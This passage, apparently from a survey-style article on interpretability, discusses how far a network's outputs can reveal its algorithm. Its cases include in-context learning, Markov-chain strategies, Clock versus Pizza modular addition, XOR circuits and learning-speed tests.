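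Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on problems with 20 coefficients. To get a prediction from every layer, they froze the network and trained a new output stage for each layer. They compared the errors of these predictions with those of each algorithm after different numbers of steps, and recorded the number that matched best. From about the third layer to the ninth, each additional layer corresponded to roughly three more Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

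This experiment needed access to the activations, so it isn't purely output evidence. Another of their tests comes closer, using inputs that varied 100 times as much in some directions as in others. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps on these inputs, because a step small enough for the steep directions makes little progress in the shallow ones. The transformer still performed about as well as 21 iterations of Newton's method, as it had on the easier data. A 12-layer network can't run 2,000 steps at one step per layer, so this rules out the simplest version of the gradient descent hypothesis.

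The match doesn't establish that the network uses Newton's method. BFGS, another fast algorithm, showed a similar match, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some method of this "second-order" kind, which accounts for how the slope changes. They also prove that a transformer can run Newton's method, but their construction uses one layer per iteration plus eight more. Twelve layers would allow four iterations, and the trained network matched 21, so it must be doing something more efficient than the construction. They mention later work in which a variant of gradient descent achieved similar speed, so "gradient descent" is too broad a candidate to rule out as a whole.

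The same paper compares two systems with similar accuracy but different procedures. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input in order and has limited memory, was about as accurate overall as Newton's method stopped after five iterations. When the researchers tested both on examples already in the prompt, the LSTM did better on recent examples than on early ones, while Newton's method did equally well on both. The LSTM's pattern is what we'd expect from an algorithm that updates its estimate after each example and gradually loses information about older ones.

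### Order matters in a real language model

Networks trained only on regression may learn differently from language models trained on ordinary text. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) tested the gradient descent hypothesis on LLaMA-7B by checking whether the order of the examples in the prompt matters. Standard gradient descent averages the error over all the examples before each step, so their order can't affect the result. If in-context learning is equivalent to it, reordering the examples shouldn't change the model's output probabilities.

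The model's probabilities varied considerably when it was shown the same eight examples of a news classification task in ten different orders. They varied more than when the researchers trained the model on those examples with SGD and Adam, two variants of gradient descent that depend on the order of the examples.

For that model, this result rules out every procedure that ignores the order of the examples, including exact versions of order-blind gradient descent, least squares and ridge regression. It doesn't rule out an imperfect version of any of them that gives later examples slightly more influence. It also doesn't count against the regression results, because a network whose predictions stay very close to those of least squares can't be very sensitive to order.

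Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most probable tokens after in-context learning with the ten most probable after training on the same examples. The overlap was small, which they take as further evidence that the mechanisms differ. But the overlap was also small between most pairs of models trained by gradient descent with different step sizes and training lengths. If two versions of the same candidate disagree that much, a network's disagreement with one of them is weak evidence against the candidate in general. Shen and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the equivalence of in-context learning and gradient descent is an open hypothesis.

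### Four ways to continue a sequence

In regression, the network outputs one number per prompt, but Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, chose a task where it outputs a whole distribution. They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains. A Markov chain moves between a fixed set of states (ten here), and the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. A table of these probabilities, the transition matrix, defines the chain. The researchers generated between 4 and 2,048 chains in advance and drew each training sequence from one of them, chosen at random.

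A network could predict the next state in at least four ways, which come from combining two choices. It can use unigrams (counts of single states) or bigrams (counts of pairs of neighbouring states). It can estimate the probabilities from the prompt alone, which the paper calls inference, or identify which training chain probably generated the prompt, which the paper calls retrieval.

- **Unigram inference** predicts each state as often as it has appeared in the prompt.
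- **Bigram inference** looks at what has followed the current state. With *k* states, it gives state *j* after state *i* the probability (1 + *n*ᵢⱼ)/(*k* + *n*ᵢ), where *n*ᵢⱼ counts the moves from *i* to *j* and *n*ᵢ counts all moves from *i*.
- **Unigram retrieval** weights each training chain by how well its long-run frequencies explain the states in the prompt, then averages the chains' predictions.
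- **Bigram retrieval** does the same, but weights each chain by the probability that it would make the moves in the prompt.

For retrieval, the probability of state *j* after the current state *i* is proportional to

Σₙ *p*ₙ *L*ₙ *T*ₙ[*i*, *j*],

where *p*ₙ is how often chain *n* occurred in training, *T*ₙ is its transition matrix, and *L*ₙ is the likelihood of the prompt under that chain. The two retrieval algorithms differ only in how they calculate *L*ₙ.

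As a small example, take two states, A and B, and a network trained equally often on two chains. One chain switches state 90% of the time, and the other stays put 90% of the time. The table shows the probability each algorithm gives to B after the prompt ABABABA, and after the same letters in a different order:

| Algorithm | After ABABABA | After AAABBBA |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram inference | 43% | 43% |
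| Bigram inference | 80% | 40% |
| Unigram retrieval | 50% | 50% |
| Bigram retrieval | 90% | 11% |

After ABABABA, both bigram algorithms make B the most likely state, but one gives it a probability of 80% and the other 90%. We can therefore tell them apart using the network's probabilities, but not using its top choice alone.

### Shuffling the prompt and looking for old chains

Park and colleagues based a test on the difference between the columns. Shuffling the prompt preserves the counts of single states but scrambles the pairs, so it should worsen predictions based on bigrams without affecting those based on unigrams. They estimated the network's transition matrix from its output probabilities before and after shuffling, and measured how much shuffling increased the estimate's distance from the true matrix. To scale the result from 0 to 1, they divided this increase by the error of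 a predictor that uses only the chain's long-run frequencies.

Another test detects retrieval. The researchers gave the network a sequence from a chain it had never seen and again estimated the transition matrix *T̂* it was using. They then found the closest matrix in the training set and the closest in an equally large set of new random matrices. The score is

1 − min KL(*T*_train‖*T̂*) / min KL(*T*_random‖*T̂*),

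averaged over many sequences, with negative values set to zero. A network with no preference for its training chains should score about 0, and one that reproduces a training chain exactly scores 1. The sets have to be the same size, because the best match in a larger set will usually be closer by chance alone.

Neither test requires fitting any of the four algorithms, but together the tests divided the networks into four groups that matched the algorithms. Networks trained on few chains used retrieval, and those trained on many used inference. With more training, the networks switched from unigrams to bigrams. When the researchers compared the output distributions directly, each algorithm had a low KL divergence from the networks in its group.

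One especially clear input repeated the sequence 0, 1, 2, a pattern the random chains would almost never produce. A network in the bigram inference group continued it perfectly. After further training moved the same network towards bigram retrieval, its accuracy fell to one in three because it now followed the training chain with the most similar transitions.

Park and colleagues also gave Markov sequences to Llama 3.1. The model wasn't told what kind of sequences they were, and its error fell between those of unigram and bigram inference. Many other procedures could have an error in that range, so this isn't evidence that the model mixes the two. The researchers suggest comparing its probabilities with each algorithm's, as they did for the small networks.

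### Fitting a mixture

Many networks were between groups, so Park and colleagues modelled each one as a weighted average of the four algorithms. They chose the weights *w*ₐ that minimise

E[(*p*_network(**x**) − Σₐ *w*ₐ*p*ₐ(**x**))²], with every *w*ₐ ≥ 0 and Σₐ *w*ₐ = 1,

where *p*ₐ(**x**) is algorithm *a*'s distribution for the prompt **x**. The fit was very close, with a remaining squared error of around 0.001, rising to about 0.005 where one algorithm was giving way to another.

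Because the weights were adjustable, the mixture needed testing on new data. The researchers fitted the weights using only sequences from the training chains, then used the same weights to predict the network's performance on chains it had never seen. For a network trained on 64 chains, the weights moved from unigram inference to bigram inference, and after about 1,000 training steps began to move slowly towards bigram retrieval. Bigram retrieval is slightly better than bigram inference on familiar chains and much worse on unfamiliar ones. The mixture therefore correctly predicted that performance on unfamiliar chains would improve suddenly and then get worse, even as performance on familiar chains kept improving.

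They also repeated the fit with four arbitrary algorithms, such as one that always predicts state 0. The weights hardly changed during training, and the four groups did not appear. When all eight algorithms were fitted together, the arbitrary ones got almost no weight. So the method doesn't find meaningful groups in every list of algorithms, but these were easy to rule out, and a plausible alternative would be a harder test. The researchers did try one, a version of unigram retrieval that predicts from a chain's long-run frequencies, and it received a small weight that overlapped with unigram inference.

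### From fitted weights to predicted weights

Park and colleagues fitted three free numbers for every saved copy of a network (four weights that must add up to 1). Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, used only three for a whole set of 11 training runs. Their mixture has two parts, a memorising predictor that knows the training tasks and a generalising predictor that knows only the distribution they came from. A formula sets the weight on memorising:

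weight = 1/(1 + *e*^(−η)), with η = γ*N*^(1−α)Δ*L* − ln 2 · (*K*_M^β − *K*_G^β).

Here *N* is the number of training steps, Δ*L* is how much better memorising does on the training tasks, and *K*_M and *K*_G are the complexities of the two predictors, measured by the compressed size of their code and data. The free parameters are α, β and γ. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours generalising. The advantage of memorising grows with *N* and can eventually outweigh the complexity term.

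After fitting the parameters on some combinations of training length and number of tasks, the researchers predicted the networks' outputs on the others. Across many network designs, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variation in the outputs on linear regression. That figure may make the formula look better than it is, because any sensible predictor gets close to the right answer once it has seen enough examples. In a more specific test, the formula predicted which of the two predictors a network was closer to, with a correlation of at least 0.98 on all three kinds of task the researchers studied.

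This success covers new training conditions but not unfamiliar inputs, which Wurgaft and colleagues list as future work. The comparison also assumes that two predictors are enough. It places the network on a scale from 0 at the generalising predictor to 1 at the memorising one, according to which it is closer to. A score of 0.5 could mean that the network is an even mixture of the two, or that it is equally far from both and resembles neither, so the absolute distances have to be checked too.

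Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, returned to the four Markov algorithms. They first identified the algorithms from the networks' output distributions, then looked inside the networks and found a different circuit for each algorithm. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains went straight to memorising. With more chains, networks learned bigram inference first and later switched to retrieval. Above an estimated limit of about 7,000 chains, they should never switch.

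That agreement between outputs and circuits is encouraging, but the same study gives two reasons for caution. Early in training on many chains, the networks' outputs were close to those of both unigram algorithms, because both algorithms gave every state nearly the same probability. Full distributions can't separate candidates that make nearly the same predictions. When Gibson and colleagues blocked the circuit that normally carries out bigram inference, sufficiently wide networks still went through the same four phases by another mechanism.

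### Averages can hide switching

If a weighted average gives two algorithms equal weight, the network might blend their predictions on every input, or it might use one algorithm on half the inputs and the other on the rest.

In 1987 the psychologist Robert Siegler showed that average solution times can be misleading about how children add. The average time rose with the smaller of the two numbers, as if children always counted up from the larger one. But when he asked them after each problem how they had solved it, they reported using that method only about a third of the time. On the other problems, they said they had remembered the answer, counted from one or done something else.

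With a network, we can check the fit on each input. Suppose one algorithm gives the correct token a probability of 90% and another gives it 50%. If the network blends them equally, it outputs 70% every time, and the fitted mixture has no error. If it instead switches between them, using each on half the inputs, the fitted weights are the same, but the mixture is off by 20 percentage points on every input.

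This check works only where the algorithms disagree. If they give 82% and 80%, switching between them leaves an error of one point, which is easy to miss. Bigram inference and bigram retrieval can be that close on long sequences from familiar chains, so the small errors in Park and colleagues' fits don't rule out switching there. One of their results even points towards switching, because their networks always did slightly better on unfamiliar chains than the fitted mixture predicted. Park and colleagues suggest that the networks may use retrieval more on familiar sequences, which a mixture with fixed weights can't represent.

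Letting the weights vary with the input could account for a network that switches between algorithms but, as with the bracket mixtures, the researcher has to write down the rule for setting the weights in advance. Otherwise, if one algorithm gives a token a probability of 20% and another gives it 80%, some choice of weights reproduces any probability in between. The rule might, for example, give retrieval more weight when one training chain fits the prompt much better than the others, and the researcher could then test that rule on new inputs.

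### Error consistency

Even when we only know which questions each system got right, we can compare a network with a candidate question by question. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, do this with a measure called error consistency, which shows whether two systems make mistakes on the same inputs more often than we would expect by chance, given their accuracies.

If the accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the errors are independent, the two systems should both be right or both be wrong on a share

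*c*_exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

of the questions. If the observed share is *c*_obs, error consistency is

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp)/(1 − *c*_exp).

Suppose both systems are 90% accurate and they agree in this sense on 94% of the questions. Chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%, so κ is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. The difference between 94% and 82% understates how much their errors overlap, since both systems are wrong on seven out of 100 questions, compared with one if their errors were independent.

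Geirhos and colleagues used the measure to compare image-recognition networks with people. In all three experiments with altered images, the networks' errors were more consistent with one another than people's errors were. In two of the three, consistency between networks and people was close to zero, which suggests that networks and people recognise those images in different ways.

Even a high κ can't distinguish algorithms that always give the same outputs for the same inputs, such as Quicksort and Mergesort, an example from Geirhos and colleagues. κ can also rise because two systems find the same questions hard. Suppose both systems are perfect on 80% of the questions and guess independently on the other 20%, with an even chance of being right. Both score 90% and agree on 90% of the questions, so κ is 0.44. Calculating κ separately for questions of similar difficulty would remove most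 of this effect.

Geirhos and colleagues argue that a κ of zero means two systems are not using the same strategy, but that holds only if the errors come from the strategy. Two copies of one network that make mistakes purely through random sampling would also have a κ near zero. Asking each system the same questions twice gives a baseline, because a network whose errors aren't consistent between runs can't be expected to match a candidate's errors.

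For arithmetic, comparing the answers themselves is better when they are available, because error consistency counts two different wrong answers, such as 87 and 78 for 32 + 45, as agreement.

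## What outputs cannot settle

All of these comparisons depend on which inputs the researcher tries and how much of the output is visible. More inputs and better measurements would rule out more candidates, but some would survive any number of tests.

### Untested inputs

There are 2⁴⁰ strings of forty brackets, or about 1.1 trillion. If a network gets a million of them right, a huge number of yes/no functions still fit the results, because the answer for each untested string could be yes or no. Kripke made the same point about addition with his invented function, quus.

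Random testing can bound a network's error rate, but it can't rule out errors on particular untested inputs. If the true error rate were 3/*n*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* tests would be (1 − 3/*n*)ⁿ, or about 5% for large *n*. A million correct answers therefore give 95% confidence that the error rate is below three in a million. If the tests were drawn uniformly from all strings of forty brackets, the network could still be wrong on up to 3.3 million of them, so it might be using a heuristic that fails only on those strings.

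On a small task, a researcher can test a network on every possible input. In addition modulo 59, for example, each input is a whole number from 0 to 58 and totals wrap round to 0 when they reach 59, so there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions. Asking them all gives us the complete function, but we still don't know which algorithm the network uses to compute it.

### Different machines, same behaviour

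In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore asked what an experimenter can learn about a machine by giving it inputs and watching its outputs. Suppose that pressing a button switches a lamp on and off. A machine with two internal states can do this, but so can one that cycles through four states, with the lamp lit in every other one. An experimenter cannot tell which machine it is by pressing the button and watching the lamp, however many times they press it.

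Another machine might behave like this for a thousand presses and then leave the lamp off for good. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment, some machine with different behaviour would have given the same results. He also proved that a long enough experiment can identify a machine's behaviour completely if the experimenter knows the maximum number of states and the machine can get from any state to any other. A machine that changes its behaviour after a thousand presses needs about a thousand states, so a limit of ten states would exclude it. But no such limit would help tell the two-state lamp from the four-state one.

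The philosopher Ned Block described a more extreme case in 1981. His imaginary machine stores every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. It finds the conversation so far and gives the next stored reply. For that hour it would seem as intelligent as a person, but it only looks up replies. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

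The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two programs weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm. Weak equivalence is the same as behavioural equivalence. Pylyshyn thought that reaction times could help establish strong equivalence, since different algorithms are slow on different problems.

Reaction times can be ambiguous too, as the psychologist James Townsend showed in the 1970s. Suppose that a person searches a list of *n* items in memory, and the total time grows in proportion to *n*. The obvious explanation is a serial search, which checks one item after another. But a parallel search with limited capacity can give the same times:

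- In the serial search, each item takes a random time with an exponential distribution and mean *t*. All *n* items take *nt* on average.
- In the parallel search, all *n* items share the same capacity, so each one alone would take *nt* on average. The first of them to finish takes only *t* on average, because the minimum of *n* exponential times with mean *nt* is exponential with mean *t*.
- The remaining *n* − 1 items then share the capacity, and the next one again takes *t* on average. This continues until the search is complete.

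The two searches have the same distribution of total times, so timing the whole search can't tell them apart, however precise the clock. Townsend later worked out other experiments that can. Similarly, if a model's reasoning text is hidden and only the number of tokens is visible, that number may not be enough to tell two algorithms apart.

### Clock and Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two small transformers that had both learned to add modulo 59 perfectly, and concluded that they used different algorithms.

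The Clock algorithm, which earlier researchers had discovered, is easiest to follow on a 12-hour clock. To add 10 and 3, it places them at 300° and 90°, adds the angles to get 390°, and reads off 30°, which is 1 o'clock. In general, it represents a number *a* as the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*) on a circle. Here *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, where *p* is the number at which totals wrap round and *k* is a whole number that sets the spacing of the points. It adds the angles by multiplying coordinates:

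cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*,

with a similar formula for the sine. The logit for each possible answer *c* is then

cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*),

which is highest when *c* is correct.

The Pizza algorithm starts with the same points but takes the midpoint between them. The midpoint's coordinates are

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)).

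The part in the second bracket depends only on *a* + *b*, so all pairs with the same total have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The network has to work out which line it is, as if finding the slice of pizza that a piece of pepperoni is on. It can do this with absolute values, without multiplying its inputs together. The logit for *c* is

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*).

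This is the Clock logit multiplied by a factor that doesn't depend on *c*. The factor can't change which answer has the highest logit unless it is zero, which happens when the two numbers are exactly opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite. The networks also combined several circles with different values of *k*, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle can be closer together on another.

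The two algorithms therefore choose the same answers but differ in how strongly they favour them. These sums all equal 1 on a 12-hour clock:

| Sum | Clock's logit for the correct answer | Pizza's logit for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 + 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 1.00 | 0.26 |

The two formulas are behaviourally equivalent if the researcher sees only the chosen answer, but not if the logits are visible. Swapping *a* and *b* doesn't help tell them apart in either case, since it leaves both formulas unchanged.

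### Logits and gradients

Zhong and colleagues turned the difference in logits into a score called distance irrelevance. They took the correct answer's logit for every pair (*a*, *b*) and calculated

average standard deviation among pairs with the same *a* − *b* / standard deviation among all pairs.

The score is 0 if the logit depends only on the difference between the numbers. Uniform attention gives both inputs the same fixed weight. The network that used it scored 0.17, which fits Pizza. The network with ordinary attention scored 0.85, which rules out pure Pizza.

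A perfect Clock gives the correct answer the same logit for every input, so its score would be 0/0. A real Clock network's score therefore describes its imperfections. A high score means only that these imperfections don't vary with *a* − *b*, which isn't direct evidence that the network adds angles.

Another test uses gradients, which measure how much a logit changes when an input's representation changes slightly. The Pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two points, so a small change to either point has the same effect. Under the Clock formula, the effect of changing one point depends on the other. The two gradients have equal length and an angle of *w*(*a* − *b*) between them. Their cosine similarity, a measure of how closely their directions agree, is cos *w*(*a* − *b*), which averages zero over all pairs.

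The measured averages were 99% for the uniform-attention network and 33% for the other. The low score rules out pure Pizza, but 33% is well above the zero that a pure Clock should give. Zhong and colleagues suggest that some networks are hybrids, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas. This test can't be run from outside the network, because the inputs are whole numbers and the representations that the researchers nudged are internal.

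A good overall fit can mislead here too. Suppose a network follows the Pizza formula exactly and a researcher fits the Clock formula to its logits. Over all pairs, |cos| averages 2/π and its square averages 1/2, so the Clock formula explains (2/π)² ÷ 1/2, or 81%, of the variation. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, obtained the same figure from artificial data and also found that Pizza formulas explain 81% of a pure Clock's logits. A researcher who had thought of only one of the algorithms might easily accept it when the network was using the other.

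### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute that these are different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that both are versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under the exact theorem, for example, a number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. In the approximate version, each circle narrows the answer to a set of likely numbers, and combining several circles identifies one. McCracken and colleagues compare both networks' methods to implementations of breadth-first search, which use the same algorithm whether they store the waiting items in a queue or a linked list.

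In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined the two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had used as examples and found nearly identical patterns in the first layer after attention. Both showed the flat disc expected from adding two points on a circle. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, neither distance irrelevance nor gradient similarity always separated the two designs.

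This is good evidence against a clean division in which one design always learns Clock and the other always learns Pizza, but weaker evidence that there is only one algorithm. We would expect overlapping scores if some networks were hybrids, and the researchers' own tables still report a very strong difference between the designs in gradient similarity and a moderate one in distance irrelevance.

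Much of the dispute is about how finely to divide algorithms. The Clock and Pizza programs produce different logits, so they are two candidates, but both belong to one family, the approximate remainder method. Logits can rule out one member of the family without ruling out the whole family.

Outputs also can't show how a network computes them, because different intermediate steps can produce Clock-like logits. Sager and colleagues found distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 in networks that receive the two numbers side by side, which rules out Pizza. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that networks of this general kind at first keep the two circles separate, rather than computing the sum of the angles in the first layer as in the original Clock account.

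The same problem can arise inside the network. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed a key Pizza step, doubling the angle of the midpoint, by listing the outputs of one part of the network for every possible input. This establishes which function the part computes, but not how.

### Four inputs and thousands of explanations

The logical function XOR is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It has only four possible input combinations, so a researcher can quickly check them all. But there are many ways to compute it, including "(*a* or *b*) and not (*a* and *b*)" and "(*a* and not *b*) or (*b* and not *a*)".

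Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then searched it exhaustively. They found 85 circuits that gave the correct answer to every input when isolated from the rest of the network. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates.

They also tested the two formulas above by looking for neurons that could correspond to each intermediate step. They found 159 mappings between formula and network that passed every interchange intervention, including some for each formula. So even with full access to the network, they could not tell which formula it used. Allowing formulas up to three steps deep would have given them 56 candidates to test.

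The 159 mappings represent fewer than 159 algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues count the same formula in two different sets of neurons as two explanations, so the ambiguity is slightly less severe than the count suggests. But the perfect scores for two different formulas are a real problem, and larger networks were more ambiguous. The median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

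In 2026, other researchers tried to choose between XOR circuits using harder output tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each and again found several circuits that were right on all four inputs. They then compared the circuits' logits with the whole network's on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the usual range, such as 0 and 10.

When the network was trained with noise, these tests could not clearly separate the two best circuits. When it was trained without noise, the tests gave conflicting results, because one circuit did better on noisy inputs and another did better on out-of-range inputs. These circuits aren't behaviourally equivalent, since their logits differ. But none of them matches the whole network everywhere, and there is no obvious reason to prefer a circuit that does better on one test to a circuit that does better on another.

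### Networks that make no mistakes

As a network improves, its outputs rule out more incorrect algorithms but become less useful for choosing between correct ones. A network that correctly classifies every bracket string as balanced or unbalanced can't just be checking for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. But it could be tracking the nesting depth or repeatedly deleting matched pairs, and it makes no errors that would help us tell which.

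Errors also become harder to collect as training reduces noise. For a long sum of two random numbers, Wen and colleagues' noisy-carry formula gives an average error rate of about 0.8σ per digit, where σ is the amount of noise. At σ = 0.05, about 4% of digits are wrong, so 2,500 digits give about a hundred errors. If training reduces σ to 0.0005, a hundred errors require about 250,000 digits.

A precise candidate can still help us choose which inputs to test. In 144,444 + 255,555, every column after the first adds up to 9, so the carry potential at the first digit is 0.99999. Even with σ at 0.0005, a network using the noisy carry should write 4 instead of 3 as the first digit almost half the time. If it never does, either the noise is far smaller than that or the candidate is wrong. But repeated success on such sums can't show which exact method of addition the network uses, because every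 exact method predicts it.

### Tables too large to store

Behavioural equivalence would be a much bigger problem if networks had unlimited size. A complete table for adding two 20-digit numbers needs about 10²⁰ × 10²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ entries. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights can store 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so even at one bit per entry, the table would be more than 10²⁶ times too large. Limits on size and on the number of sequential steps rule out many candidates that no output test could.

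Block anticipated this objection to his conversation machine and replied that his argument only needed the machine to be logically possible. That's a reasonable reply for a philosopher asking what intelligence is, but a researcher studying a real network can rule out the machine as a candidate.

The size argument rules out only a complete, uncompressed table. A network could easily store the 100 sums of single digits, or the million sums of two three-digit groups, and combine them with a procedure for carrying. A table that uses patterns in addition to save space is already partly an algorithm.

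Small tasks need another argument against a lookup table, because the table for addition modulo 59 has only 3,481 entries. Researchers can withhold some pairs from training and test the network on them. Sager and colleagues withheld 40% of the pairs in addition modulo 31. Their standard networks still got more than 99% of those pairs right, whereas a table of the training pairs would do no better than chance on them.

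### Recovering the weights from outputs

For some networks, outputs determine far more than a function on a short list of inputs. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero when their total input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. The output of such a network is made of flat pieces, with a bend wherever a neuron switches on or off.

Suppose a network has one input, two hidden neurons and the output

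*f*(*x*) = 2 max(0, *x* − 1) + 3 max(0, *x* − 4).

The graph is flat up to 1, has a slope of 2 from 1 to 4, and has a slope of 5 after 4. Someone who sees only the graph can tell that one neuron switches on at 1 and adds 2 to the slope, while the other switches on at 4 and adds 3.

Two ambiguities remain because they don't affect the output. The neurons can swap places, and a neuron's incoming weights can double if its outgoing weights halve. In 2020, David Rolnick and Konrad Kording showed how to use the bends to recover the weights of many deeper ReLU networks, apart from these symmetries. The same year, Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert proved that every design whose layers never get wider from input to output includes some networks whose weights are determined by their complete function, apart from the same two symmetries.

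The results on ReLU networks don't contradict Moore. They restrict the kind of network and allow the researcher to try any real number as input, whereas Moore's rival machines can have any internal design. The researcher also needs outputs precise enough to locate the bends. Even then, some networks remain ambiguous, for example because a neuron that never switches on produces no bend.

Current language models don't meet these conditions. Their inputs are discrete tokens, so an outside user can't move smoothly from one input to another, and attention makes their internal calculations more complicated than a piecewise linear function. Developers may also round or hide the output probabilities.

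Even when the method works, it recovers only the network's weights, and the researcher must still work out what algorithm they implement. Internal analysis usually starts with the weights already known. Méloux and colleagues had every weight of their XOR network and still couldn't find a unique explanation.

### Learning speed

Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, proposes the speed at which a network learns a new task as another kind of behavioural evidence. The algorithms "double the input, then add 2" and "add 1, then double" always give the same answer, because 2*x* + 2 = 2(*x* + 1). To compute 4*x* + 2 instead, the first needs one change, from doubling to multiplying by 4, while the second needs two, because it becomes 4(*x* + ½). For 4*x* + 4, the first needs two changes and the second needs one. A network that learns 4*x* + 2 faster than 4*x* + 4 may therefore be using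 the first algorithm.

Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (*Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, 2025) tried to identify the algorithm used by each of 100 small networks that had all learned to compute 2*x* + 2. They retrained copies of each network on six pairs of new functions and assigned an algorithm if at least five pairs favoured it. They classified 13 networks as computing 2*x* + 2 (doubling, then adding 2) and 54 as computing 2(*x* + 1) (adding 1, then doubling), and left 33 unclassified. Accuracy did not distinguish the groups, even on numbers outside the training range.

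If each comparison were a coin toss, only about 22% of networks would have met the standard, so the 67% that did is far too many to be chance. But the six pairs were very similar to one another, such as 4*x* + 2 against 4*x* + 4 and 8*x* + 2 against 8*x* + 8. Any lasting quirk that made a network faster on one pair would probably affect the others too. The result is strong evidence that the networks differ consistently, but much weaker evidence that they differ in which of these two algorithms they use.

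The size of the initial error doesn't explain the majority. With inputs spread evenly from −50 to 50, the new functions that favour 2(*x* + 1) start with an average squared error about 0.1% larger than their partners'. If initial error decided which function a network learned faster, we'd expect the partners to have a slight advantage.

Morrison and colleagues built a network by hand whose parts visibly double the input and then add 2. With ordinary training, its learning speed indicated 2*x* + 2. When they changed the training rule so that it also pulled the weights towards one another, the learning speed indicated 2(*x* + 1). The network was identical at the start of both runs, so it was already running the same steps. Morrison accepts that, on his definition, a network's algorithm depends on how it learns. This counts against relying on learning speed alone to find out which steps a trained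 network is using now.

Sager and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 31 in two ways, and their checks indicated the same Fourier-based algorithm in both. The standard method concentrated the work in about 154 of the 256 first-layer neurons, while the other spread it over nearly all of them. When retrained on subtraction, the concentrated networks took 640 passes through the data and the others took 1,540. Removing the nearly unused neurons from the concentrated networks raised their time to about 1,200 passes. Much of the difference in speed therefore came from the spare neurons rather than from the algorithm.

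Many candidate algorithms also make no prediction about learning speed. Brook trained the same small transformer on two multiplication tables, each with 104 elements. Among the runs that succeeded, one table typically took about twice as long to learn as the other. Neither of the two leading accounts of how such networks multiply predicted this, because both describe only the finished network.

Learning speed would be more convincing evidence with a calibration test. Researchers could build networks known to use each candidate algorithm, match them for size, spare neurons and training rule, and check whether they can correctly identify each network's algorithm from how fast it learns. They could then test a network whose algorithm is unknown, provided they have permission to retrain it.

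## Testing the surviving candidates inside the network

Candidates that give the same outputs may still differ in their intermediate steps. Suppose two candidates survive for a model that answers 36 + 59 in a single pass. One is longhand addition, which computes a carry, and the other combines a rough estimate of the total with an exact last digit.

A researcher can test for each of these intermediate variables by replacing the state that holds it with the state from another sum. If the model uses longhand, replacing the carry state with the one from 31 + 52, which has no carry, should change the answer from 95 to 85. If the model uses an estimate, replacing that state with the one from 21 + 42 should change the answer to 65, the number near 63 that ends in 5. A network that runs one procedure lacks the state that the other procedure's test replaces.

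A candidate should also specify at which token and after which layer its variable appears. Sometimes the rival candidates all contain much the same information and differ mainly in the layer after which it appears.

### Four ways to combine four shuffles

Li and colleagues wrote pseudo-code for four ways of tracking shuffled objects, then tested which of them language models use. They trained models to give the arrangement of three or five objects after each shuffle in a sequence of 100. Most of the internal tests used Pythia-160M, a small model with 12 layers.

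Here is an example with three objects that start in the order ABC:

1. Swap the first two.
2. Swap the last two.
3. Move the first to the end.
4. Swap the first two.

The sequential algorithm applies one shuffle at a time. It goes through BAC, BCA and CAB, and ends at ACB.

The associative algorithm combines neighbouring shuffles first. Shuffles 1 and 2 together move the first object to the end, and shuffles 3 and 4 together swap the first and last objects. Doing both in order turns ABC into BCA and then into ACB. Every extra layer doubles the number of shuffles the algorithm can combine.

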